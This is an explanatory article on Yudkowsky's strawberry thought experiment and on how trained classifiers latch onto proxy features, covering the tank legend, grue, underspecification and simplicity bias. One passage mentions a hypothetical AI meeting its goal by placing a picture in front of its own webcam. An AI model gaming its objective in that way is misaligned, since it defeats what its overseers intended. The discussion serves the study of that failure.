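# Yudkowsky's strawberry example and how trained systems learn the wrong feature

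## The example and where it comes from

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which people build a program by giving it examples to learn from instead of writing out its rules. Yudkowsky's strawberry example is a thought experiment about one way this can go wrong even when every example is correct. It is named for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is best known for arguing that highly capable AI systems may end up pursuing things nobody wanted. The example is part of the study of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

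Suppose some people want a program that recognises strawberries in photographs. They collect a thousand pictures, mark each one "strawberry" or "not a strawberry", and train a program until it gets all thousand right. In these pictures, every strawberry is red and nothing else is. The other pictures show bananas, leaves and blue cups. A program that detects strawberries and a program that detects the colour red would both get a perfect score, so the trainers can't tell from the score which one they have. If the program has learned to detect red, it will label a picture of a red ball "strawberry".

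### The vocabulary

The thousand pictures with their marks are the training data, and each mark is a label. A program that takes in a picture and puts out a label is a classifier. Today it would almost certainly be a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that wrong labels become rarer. A feature is any property of the picture that the label can depend on, such as the amount of red or the seeds on the fruit's surface. Nobody has to list the features for a neural network. Training determines which features the network uses, and the trainers may not know what they are.

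The intended concept is what the trainers want the system to learn, here "strawberry". A proxy feature is a property that accompanies the intended concept in the training data but isn't the same thing, here "red". Most of the technical literature instead uses the term "spurious feature", a bit loosely. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of errors in image classifiers, describes a proper definition as difficult. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images for this kind of error, starts from features that often occur with a class of object but neither cause it nor result from it, and counts such a feature as spurious once the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Read strictly, this definition excludes the strawberry example, because a ripe strawberry is red as a result of being a ripe strawberry. It fits the snow in a photograph of a wolf much better, while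 "proxy feature" covers both cases.

Relying on a proxy feature isn't always a mistake. *Spawrious* points out that people also use context to recognise things. It becomes harmful when the feature alone is enough to produce the label, even though no such object is in the picture. A red ball labelled as a strawberry is a clear example.

The training distribution is the range and frequencies of cases from which the training data come. If the photographers did all their work in one greengrocer's shop, which sold strawberries and no other red produce, the shop is roughly the distribution and the thousand pictures are a sample from it. Trainers normally keep some of the pictures back and test the finished classifier on those, to make sure that it hasn't just memorised the pictures it trained on. This is a sound check for memorisation, but it can't expose a red-detector, because the held-back pictures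 come from the same shop, where detecting red is still enough to pick out the strawberries.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is trained on and those it is used on. The red ball is out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases in the training distribution. So is a pale unripe strawberry, which the red-detector wrongly rejects. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky discusses an imaginary program that plays the video game Minecraft. He argues that as long as the program is tested on the same distribution it was trained on, its errors will show up during training, and training can remove them. The red-detector makes no errors in the shop, so training there has nothing to correct, and this does no harm if the detector is only ever used in the shop.

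### The strawberries in Yudkowsky's writing

No known text by Yudkowsky contains the example in exactly this form, though some of his writings come close. It may come from a talk or an interview, or other people may have assembled it from things he wrote. Any quotation or date given for the original is somewhat suspect.

The closest is *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015), a page that Yudkowsky began in April 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and last edited in March 2016. Its teaser sets three red things, a strawberry, an apple and a cherry, against a yellow carrot, and asks what unites the three: "Are they 'red fruits' or 'red objects'?" A red ball with a label on it would settle the question, exactly as it would for the strawberry classifier. The puzzle is slightly different all the same. Red belongs to both of the candidate answers, and the doubt concerns what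 sort of thing has to be red. (Plain "fruit" fits too, since a carrot isn't one. It would take a labelled banana to decide about that.)

The article below the teaser calls the general condition "inductive ambiguity", meaning that more than one simple concept fits the data and someone has to find out which one the user meant. Yudkowsky wants the system to notice the ambiguity and ask rather than settle on the simplest candidate by itself, even when that candidate is far simpler than the rest.

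Strawberries also appear on other Arbital pages, where their colour plays no part. *Goal-concept identification*, which Yudkowsky last updated in April 2016, is about getting a request like "give me a strawberry" across to an AI so that it brings an edible strawberry and not a plastic one. Yudkowsky deliberately sets aside whether the AI would mug people for their strawberries and what "strawberry" ultimately means philosophically. People have a good enough idea of what they intend by the word, and the difficulty is to convey it. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, from September 2016, the AI's task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. One way to teach it the concept is with a training set of objects that people have sorted into strawberries and non-strawberries, though the page is mainly about the risk that the system will learn what makes a person press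 the "strawberry" button. A companion page, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, also has a teacher sorting objects, but there the risk is that the AI will learn a pattern of pixels instead of the concept "strawberry". It might then carry out its task by putting a picture in front of its own webcam.

So one page has the example's ambiguous red things, and the others have its labelled strawberries. The colour and the fruit were together by 2022, when Alexander imagined a strawberry-picking robot that tears off a man's big red nose in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*. He doesn't credit the robot to Yudkowsky.

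Yudkowsky has a second strawberry problem, which is easy to confuse with this one. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells, though not down to the molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take enormous capability, and the test is whether people could get a system that powerful to do one small job and stop, without causing wider harm. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky describes a simpler version, asking whether anyone could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". Neither problem involves colour, and both would be hard even for an AI that knew exactly what a strawberry is.

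### The tank story

Yudkowsky has repeatedly used an older story, about tanks, to illustrate how a system can learn the wrong feature. The fullest telling is in an August 2008 essay, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. In it, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each, and it classifies the remaining 100 correctly. The Pentagon then tries the network on photographs of its own and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

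The 100 held-back photographs matter because they rule out a possibility Yudkowsky notes, that the network had memorised its training pictures as a hundred special cases. It had learned something general that worked on new pictures, as long as they came from the same two kinds of day. The strawberry classifier has likewise learned something general that works on new cases, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on.

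Yudkowsky called the story a parable that "might or might not be fact". On the Arbital page, he calls it one of the field's "old fables" and reverses the weather, putting the tanks in sunshine and the forest under cloud. The argument doesn't depend on the weather, but the difference between his two versions raises the question of whether the story happened.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the tank story probably never happened. Gwern collected about two dozen tellings and could not trace any of them to a primary source. The oldest in print is a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, which already calls the story a legend, though Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year does not. The details vary widely. Some versions are set in the early days of neural networks and others in the 1991 Gulf War. The tanks are American,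 Soviet or plywood. The network picks up on cloud, shadow, the time of day, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He recalled that about fifty years earlier, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't mention in the email that anyone had checked. Gwern connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their group was already processing its images in a way that discards overall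 brightness, and Kanal later said the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If that was the system Fredkin saw, his suggestion may well have been wrong, and secrecy would have kept anyone from rebutting it in public.

Decades of retelling without a single first-hand report are good evidence against the story as people tell it. The evidence for the link to Kanal and Randall is weaker. Fredkin's email names no speaker, so the link is a plausible guess based on the date and the subject.

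People still tell the tank story despite this. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, presents it as the classic example of a model learning the wrong feature, in this case blue pixels in the sky, though it qualifies the story with "legend has it". Gwern would prefer that people stop using the story. Gwern thinks it exaggerates how often this kind of failure ruins a modern system, and that a made-up case can't be used to judge how common or serious the real ones are.

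The Dreyfus article also contains a remark that applies to the strawberries whether or not the tank story is true. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one could say that it has failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it has been using a different definition all along and that the difference has only now shown up. The second description fits the red-detector well, since it learned "red" and correctly extended that to the red ball.

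### Cases that did happen

A better-documented example in Gwern's collection comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose project set out to recognise 54 classes of insect. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a picture that the answer depends on, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

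*Why Should I Trust You? (2016)*, which introduced a method for explaining a classifier's answers, describes another often-retold case, in which a classifier separates wolves from huskies by detecting snow. The experimenters wanted a bad classifier to see whether people would notice, so they trained it on just 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. This setup closely matches the strawberry example, but because it was deliberate, it is weak evidence about how often the problem arises by itself. Gwern found a 2017 article that already retells the case as an honest mistake.

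The hummingbirds in *Spurious Features Everywhere* are a more telling example of the accidental kind. They come from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs in a thousand categories, which researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. A classifier trained on ImageNet labels a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird" with high confidence. It gives the same label to a photograph of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of its categories. This counts somewhat against Gwern's reassurance, which relies on the size and variety of collections like ImageNet to eliminate such tricks.

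The hummingbird classifier also differs from the toy case in that it still recognises the thing it was meant to learn. If C is the set of pictures with a hummingbird and S the set with a feeder, the classifier answers "hummingbird" on all of C ∪ S, the pictures with a hummingbird, a feeder or both. A strawberry classifier with the same fault would still recognise a pale unripe strawberry and would get only the red ball wrong. Ordinary test scores may not fall at all, so the error can go unnoticed until somebody tests the classifier on a picture of a feeder with no bird.

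## Why the training data cannot separate "red" from "strawberry"

We can sort the thousand training pictures by colour and kind of object into a table with four cells. We will assume that half of them show strawberries.

| | Strawberry | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 0 |
| Not red | 0 | 500 |

The people who labelled the pictures sorted them by column, but the rows match the labels just as well. The strawberry rule applies the label "strawberry" to every strawberry, and the colour rule applies it to everything red. Both get all 1,000 pictures right. Only a picture from one of the empty cells, such as a red ball or an unripe strawberry, could separate them. This condition, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well, is called underdetermination.

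Two more rules also fit the pictures, because each of the two empty cells could take either label without contradicting any picture, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules. One of the additional rules accepts anything that is red or a strawberry, which is the same fault the hummingbird classifier has. The other accepts only red strawberries, so it rejects both the ball and the unripe strawberry.

The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly with more properties. If every strawberry in the shop also sits in a green punnet and nothing else does, there are eight combinations of colour, kind and punnet. The training data covers two of them. A rule can give either answer for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the data.

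### More pictures from the same shop

Collecting more pictures makes coincidences that are due to chance less likely. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that is unrelated to the class and appears in half of all examples. The probability that the n examples of the class all have it or all lack it is 2^(1−n). Suppose the photographers tossed a coin before each picture to decide whether to use the flash. The probability that they used it for all the strawberry pictures or for none is 1 with one picture, 1 in 16 with five, and about 1 in 520,000 with twenty.

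The shop sells no other red produce and no pale strawberries. So unlike the flash, colour will match the kind of produce in every picture, even if there are a million of them.

A standard theorem about learning from examples has the same limit. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give it as follows. A learner chooses among |H| rules and finds one that fits N randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of that rule is no more than ε, provided that

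N ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

For four rules, a thousand pictures and 95% confidence, ε comes to about 0.44%. This guarantee assumes that the training examples and the later ones come from one fixed distribution. All four rules have an error rate of zero in the shop, so the guarantee holds there whichever rule the classifier has learned, but it doesn't cover objects from anywhere else.

The same goes for held-out pictures from the shop, and some software creates this kind of test by default. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Sara Beery criticised off-the-shelf tools that split a collection at random into training and test pictures, which often gives people falsely high expectations. Beery accepts narrow data when the claims are equally narrow. Someone who has trained a system to identify individual macaques in one national park can reasonably make claims about that park,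 as long as the test allows for how the animals change over time.

Researchers sometimes deliberately remove counterexamples, the labelled cases where the proxy feature and the intended concept would give different labels, from the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took a collection of restaurant reviews and kept only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. From the remaining 4,038 training examples, the model learned to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appeared. The researchers tested it on 4,279 counterexamples, which were complaints that mention the ambiance and praise that doesn't.

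*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) has an even cleaner case, which uses strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if its brackets nest properly, and the other accepts it if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Every properly nested string has equal counts, so one of the four cells is necessarily empty. The only cell left to test contains strings like ")(", which have equal counts but don't nest. The experimenters trained each model with five passes through 200,000 different strings, then tested it only on strings from that cell, which the training data left out. A score of 100% means the model learned nesting, and 0% means it learned counting.

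### What the empty cells cost in use

Suppose the classifier then labels 1,000 objects outside the shop: 300 red strawberries, 100 unripe strawberries, 200 other red things and 400 things that are neither red nor strawberries. The colour rule wrongly rejects the 100 unripe strawberries and wrongly accepts the 200 other red things, so its error rate is 30%. It labels 500 objects "strawberry" and is right about 300 of them, so its precision is 60%. It finds 300 of the 400 strawberries, so its recall is 75%.

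In general, the error rate of the colour rule is

P(red and not a strawberry) + P(a strawberry and not red).

The training data contained no examples in these two cells. The classifier is the same in both places, but both probabilities are zero in the shop and 0.2 and 0.1 among the 1,000 new objects.

The four rules that were tied in training now come apart:

| Rule | Red ball | Unripe strawberry | Errors in 1,000 | Precision | Recall |
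|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | no | yes | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Red | yes | no | 300 | 60% | 75% |
| Red or a strawberry | yes | yes | 200 | 67% | 100% |
| Red and a strawberry | no | no | 100 | 100% | 75% |

Testing the classifier only on a red ball can't confirm that it has learned to recognize strawberries. A classifier that correctly rejects the ball may still have learned to accept only ripe strawberries, so it also needs to be tested on an unripe one.

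How much the shift matters depends on what share of objects falls into the two cells. In a second shop where one item in a hundred is a tomato and all the strawberries are ripe, the colour rule would be wrong 1% of the time, which many people would accept. Random testing can also easily miss rare cells. If only one object in a thousand falls into either cell, a random test of 1,000 objects from the place of use has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. The classifier would then get a perfect score even though the testers had sampled from the right place.

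### How much one red ball is worth

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, quantifies the difference between an ordinary picture and a counterexample. The prior odds are how strongly the learner favours one rule over another before seeing any data. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the first rule divided by their probability under the second, gives the odds after seeing the data.

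Suppose the learner starts out favouring the colour rule by 100 to 1, and 5% of labels are wrong at random. Under either rule, the label "strawberry" on a picture of a red strawberry has a probability of 0.95, as does the label "not a strawberry" on a picture of a leaf, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A wrong label on a picture from the shop counts equally against both rules, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a thousand such pictures.

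A red ball labelled "not a strawberry" is different. Under the strawberry rule the label is correct, which has a probability of 0.95. Under the colour rule it has to be one of the mistakes, with a probability of 0.05. The odds for colour therefore shrink by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 with each such picture:

| Red non-strawberries labelled "no" | Odds for colour over strawberry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 |
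| 1 | about 5.3 to 1 |
| 2 | about 0.28 to 1 |
| 3 | about 0.015 to 1 |

By the third red ball, the strawberry rule is ahead by nearly 70 to 1. If the labels were noisier, with one in five wrong, each red ball would multiply the odds by only 4, and it would take four balls to put the strawberry rule ahead. The calculation also assumes that the labelling mistakes are independent. A hundred pictures of the same ball, all labelled by one person who is firmly mistaken about it, provide less evidence than a hundred independent labels.

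A more serious assumption is that the learner already considers both rules as hypotheses. A program that receives only the average colour of each picture could not learn "strawberry" from any number of red balls, because it cannot represent the concept. The balls would count against "red" and push the program towards a third rule, perhaps a particular shade of red. The MIT slides attribute a general form of this worry to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that what people call learning a concept is choosing among concepts the learner already has.

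Another question is where the 100 to 1 comes from. Elliott Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, applies the same theorem to a closely related puzzle. He points out that when two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, any difference in their later probabilities must come from the priors. He is suspicious of such priors. If they only report how confident somebody feels, he thinks, they give no reason to believe anything.

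This is a fair complaint about a scientist's priors, but it is weaker for a trained classifier. There, the prior odds can represent how often a given training method learns the colour rule rather than the strawberry rule when both fit. That frequency is part of the method's inductive bias, and people can investigate it by experiment. The calculation is still an idealisation, since a neural network doesn't apply Bayes's theorem. It shows how much evidence three red balls provide, but actual training may make poorer use of that evidence.

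### Goodman's riddle

Sober's puzzle comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and is the best-known philosophical version of the strawberry problem. Goodman first stated it in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), where he imagines drawing a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day, the end of the Second World War in Europe. Every marble is red, so we expect the next one to be red. Now let "S" mean "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red". All ninety-nine marbles are also S. If they support the prediction that the next marble will be red, they also seem to support the prediction that it will be S, which for a marble drawn after VE Day means that it won't be red.

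Goodman was criticising philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define in purely logical terms how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Their definitions make the two predictions equally well supported. Goodman creates the same problem without mentioning time, using a predicate that treats marble number 100 as an exception.

The later version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, is about emeralds. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after t will be blue rather than green.

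The logical form of "green" and "grue" can't settle which word to use for predictions. The definition of "grue" contains a time, but only for a speaker who starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman defined a partner for "grue", called "bleen", with the colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" contains a time.

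Goodman's solution was to prefer, when two hypotheses have equally good records, the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any. Sober finds this solution mystifying, because people's habit of using a word doesn't seem to be evidence about emeralds. In his view, a preference for "green" has to rest on some assumption about the world that goes beyond the observations, for example that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour.

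Stuart Russell treated the riddle as a practical problem for machine learning in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986). He warned that a machine that coins its own terms is quite likely to coin some as absurd as "grue". In his example, a traveller meets her first Italian, who speaks Italian and is called Giuseppe. She concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but not that they are all called Giuseppe. She has one instance of each generalisation, and she accepts only the first because she already knows that people in one country mostly share a language and that social groups use a variety of names.

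This suggests why the strawberry classifier's mistake looks silly to people. They know that balls, cups and cars come in every colour, and that somebody sorting groceries probably cares what the items are. A network trained from scratch on a thousand pictures from one shop has none of this knowledge.

The riddle shows that the strawberry problem is broader than the four-cell table suggests. Suppose the trainers add plenty of red balls and unripe strawberries, so that every cell is full. The data will still fit a rule that accepts strawberries until the end of 2030 and bananas from then on. No finite set of examples excludes every such rule, so the trainers have to judge which rival rules a learner might actually adopt and find examples that exclude those.

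The strawberry case differs from "grue" in two other respects. First, nobody is tempted by "grue", whereas "red" is an ordinary word, at least as entrenched as "strawberry", and a network can easily pick up the pattern. Entrenchment therefore can't settle which hypothesis to prefer. Goodman called conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible" when both have support and neither has the better-entrenched words. Second, the strawberry ambiguity is much easier to resolve, because a red ball is cheap and available today, while nobody can check an emerald after t until t arrives.

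A less famous difficulty that Goodman raised is closer to the strawberry case. Carnap had proposed a way to recover qualities such as colours from experiences, using only information about which experiences partly resemble one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this method can fail if green never occurs without black, which Goodman called the "constant companionship difficulty". Red and strawberry likewise always occur together in the shop.

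### Fifty networks with the same score

The fullest account of underdetermination in modern machine learning is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who call the problem "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A procedure that selects predictors only by their score on that data will return an arbitrary one of them, even if one that would also work outside that distribution is available.

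They separate this from a different problem, in which getting the best possible score on the training distribution requires the wrong feature. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried some of the doctors' judgment, possibly based on things that don't show in the photograph, so a classifier that ignored the ink might have scored worse. The strawberry case has no such conflict, since the strawberry rule already scores 100%. Its empty cells violate what statisticians call positivity, which roughly means that every relevant combination of features has some chance of turning up in the data.

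Epidemic models provide a simple mathematical example. In a standard model, the early growth rate of infections is β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. We can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 per day and D = 5 days, and also if β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the two curves are practically the same at first. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of settings that both fit the early data but lead to predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

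They then looked for the same thing in real image classifiers. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. On ordinary ImageNet test pictures, the fifty networks had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

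A medical test in the same study is closer to the red ball example. The researchers trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Accuracy varied more between classifiers on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers were almost identical in how well their confidence matched their actual results on the four familiar types of camera, but they differed clearly on the fifth.

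*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that differences between seeds also mean researchers need more evidence before claiming that one medical-imaging model beats another.

The experiment with fifty networks is strong evidence that a good test score doesn't settle important parts of a network's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that chance decides which rule a network learns, because all fifty networks show the fall from 76% to 20%, and the seed moves the result by only a few points either way. Pixelation destroys some information, which must explain part of the fall but can't explain all of it, because a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection still got 55.5% on the same pixelated pictures. Retraining with new seeds is also a limited way to look for rival rules. If all fifty runs of a strawberry classifier produced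 a red-detector, they would agree with one another on the red ball as well as in the shop, even though the training data still couldn't separate "red" from "strawberry".

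## Why a trained network tends to pick the colour

The thousand pictures fit the colour rule and the strawberry rule equally well, but training produces only one classifier. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit the data. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, even from the size of the numbers that represent each feature, as a classifier with only two features can show.

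### Two weights that start at zero

Suppose a classifier receives just two numbers for each picture. The colour number is +2 for a red object and −2 for any other. The shape number, which stands in for the intended concept, is +0.5 for an object shaped like a strawberry and −0.5 for any other. In the training pictures the two numbers always have the same sign. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

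score = (colour weight × colour) + (shape weight × shape).

The classifier outputs "strawberry" if the score is above zero. A logistic classifier also turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 4 gives about 98%.

Training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. Here it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Taking the derivative shows that at each step

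- the colour weight grows by 2 × η × g,
- the shape weight grows by 0.5 × η × g.

The learning rate η sets the step size, and g is the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label. Every picture has the same g because the bananas and leaves are mirror images of the strawberries, with both numbers and the label reversed.

Both weights start at zero and share the same g, so the colour weight is always exactly four times the shape weight. We can write them as 2k and 0.5k, where k grows as training goes on. The scores are then:

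| Object | From colour | From shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry | 4k | 0.25k | 4.25k |
| Red ball | 4k | −0.25k | 3.75k |
| Unripe strawberry | −4k | 0.25k | −3.75k |
| Leaf | −4k | −0.25k | −4.25k |

The red ball scores almost as high as a real strawberry, and the classifier accepts it from the first step onwards. The number that codes colour is four times as large as the one that codes shape, and its weight is also four times as large, so colour contributes sixteen times as much to the score.

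With a learning rate of 1, training goes like this:

| Steps | Colour weight | Shape weight | Probability of the wrong label in training | Probability that the red ball is a "strawberry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 10.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 7.1% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.46 | 2.0% | 96.9% |

Training can even spoil a classifier that starts out right. A classifier with a shape weight of 4 and a colour weight of 0 labels all thousand pictures correctly and rejects the red ball. But its predictions aren't fully confident, so the loss is still above zero, and gradient descent lowers it mostly by adding weight to colour. After fifteen steps, the classifier accepts the ball.

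The labels don't favour colour. If we swapped the coding, with ±2 for shape and ±0.5 for colour, the same procedure would give the red ball a score of −3.75k and reject it. If both features had the same size, the ball would score zero.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a similar linear task in which the proxy feature is sometimes wrong and the other feature is always right. Multiplying the proxy by a constant makes the gradients for its weight larger. The trained model used the proxy for the examples where it worked and memorised the exceptions. Its final loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the training examples. In the strawberry example, the maximum-margin classifier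 has weights in the ratio 4 to 1.

### Why learning slows once colour works

The growth of both weights depends on g, which falls from 50% to about 11% after a single step, almost entirely because of colour. After ten steps the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.020. Setting the shape weight to zero at that point would raise the loss only to 0.025, so colour alone leaves very little for shape to improve.

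If we train the same classifier without the colour number, the shape weight reaches 1.92 after ten steps, compared with 0.46 when colour is present. Shape is just as informative in both runs, but with colour present, the classifier is soon right about every picture, and the updates become too small to increase the shape weight much.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names and defines this effect. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, which behaves almost like a linear model during training.

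The same paper also describes a small experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, learns to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line can separate the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and vertical directions. When a slight shift of the points opens a narrow gap that a straight line fits through, the network uses only the horizontal direction. Training for longer didn't restore the curve, nor did several standard adjustments to training.

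*Gradient Starvation* points out that starvation can also be useful if the dominant feature is still reliable when the network is deployed, because it can keep the network from learning weak features that are only noise.

### Experiments on which feature wins

A neural network that receives pixels isn't given one number for colour and another for shape, so the ±2 and ±0.5 have to stand for something else. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tried to find out what makes one feature easier to learn than another.

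In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an essay for the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra introduces the question with made-up objects called "thneebs". The reader sees some red thneebs and then has to pick another from two candidates, one with the right shape and one with the right colour. People tend to go by shape, but Cotra reports that neural networks usually go by colour, and that we don't really know why colour is easier for them to learn. The essay does explain why training stops there, in much the same terms as starvation. A network that recognises red is already right about every training picture. Cotra doesn't count this as a logical error, because the training process starts from different assumptions than people do, and nobody can prove that the human ones are correct.

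In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen ran an experiment that closely matches the thneeb example. They generated 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. From these they drew training sets of 4,900 pictures in which two features always went together. For example, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. They trained two kinds of network, froze each one, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity.

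When colour and shape went together, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained network, and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to read. Hermann and Lampinen found the same order in untrained networks, where colour was the clearest feature, followed by shape and then texture. So a network's structure makes some features prominent before it has seen any labels, which is a reasonable interpretation of the ±2 and ±0.5.

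This part of the study measured what the networks represent, which isn't quite the same as what determines their answers. A further test measured the answers directly, using strings of 32 ones and zeros. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which required combining digits. When the hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the easy one only 80%, the networks still relied more on the easy one.

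*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes "easy" more precise by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using one feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. A simple feature needs only one. With a complex feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, and the boundary needs a piece between each band and the next. By this measure red is probably very simple, since a weighted sum of the pixel values gives a rough estimate of how red a picture is, but no such sum can detect a strawberry's outline wherever it appears in the picture.

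To see which features a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled selected features among the test examples so that they no longer predicted the label. In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough to predict the label by itself. Shuffling all 249 complex features didn't affect the network's performance, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance.

A similar experiment used pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. One of those networks reached 95.4% when it was trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

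In the most surprising result, networks could use a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time or complex features that were always right. They relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Without it, they learned the complex features and scored 100%. This is worse than the strawberry case, where detecting red causes no errors in the shop. The result also counts against the idea that a bias towards simple rules always protects against memorisation, which researchers had often used to explain why neural networks work well on new data.

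These tasks are artificial, and the vehicle pictures are an extreme case that pairs a very easy feature with a fairly hard one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because features had no general, rigorous definition. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. For ordinary photographs, deciding which feature is simpler is still partly a matter of judgment.

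### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The strawberry example mixes the two. A "shortcut" usually means a proxy feature that is easy to extract, and shortcut learning means relying on one.

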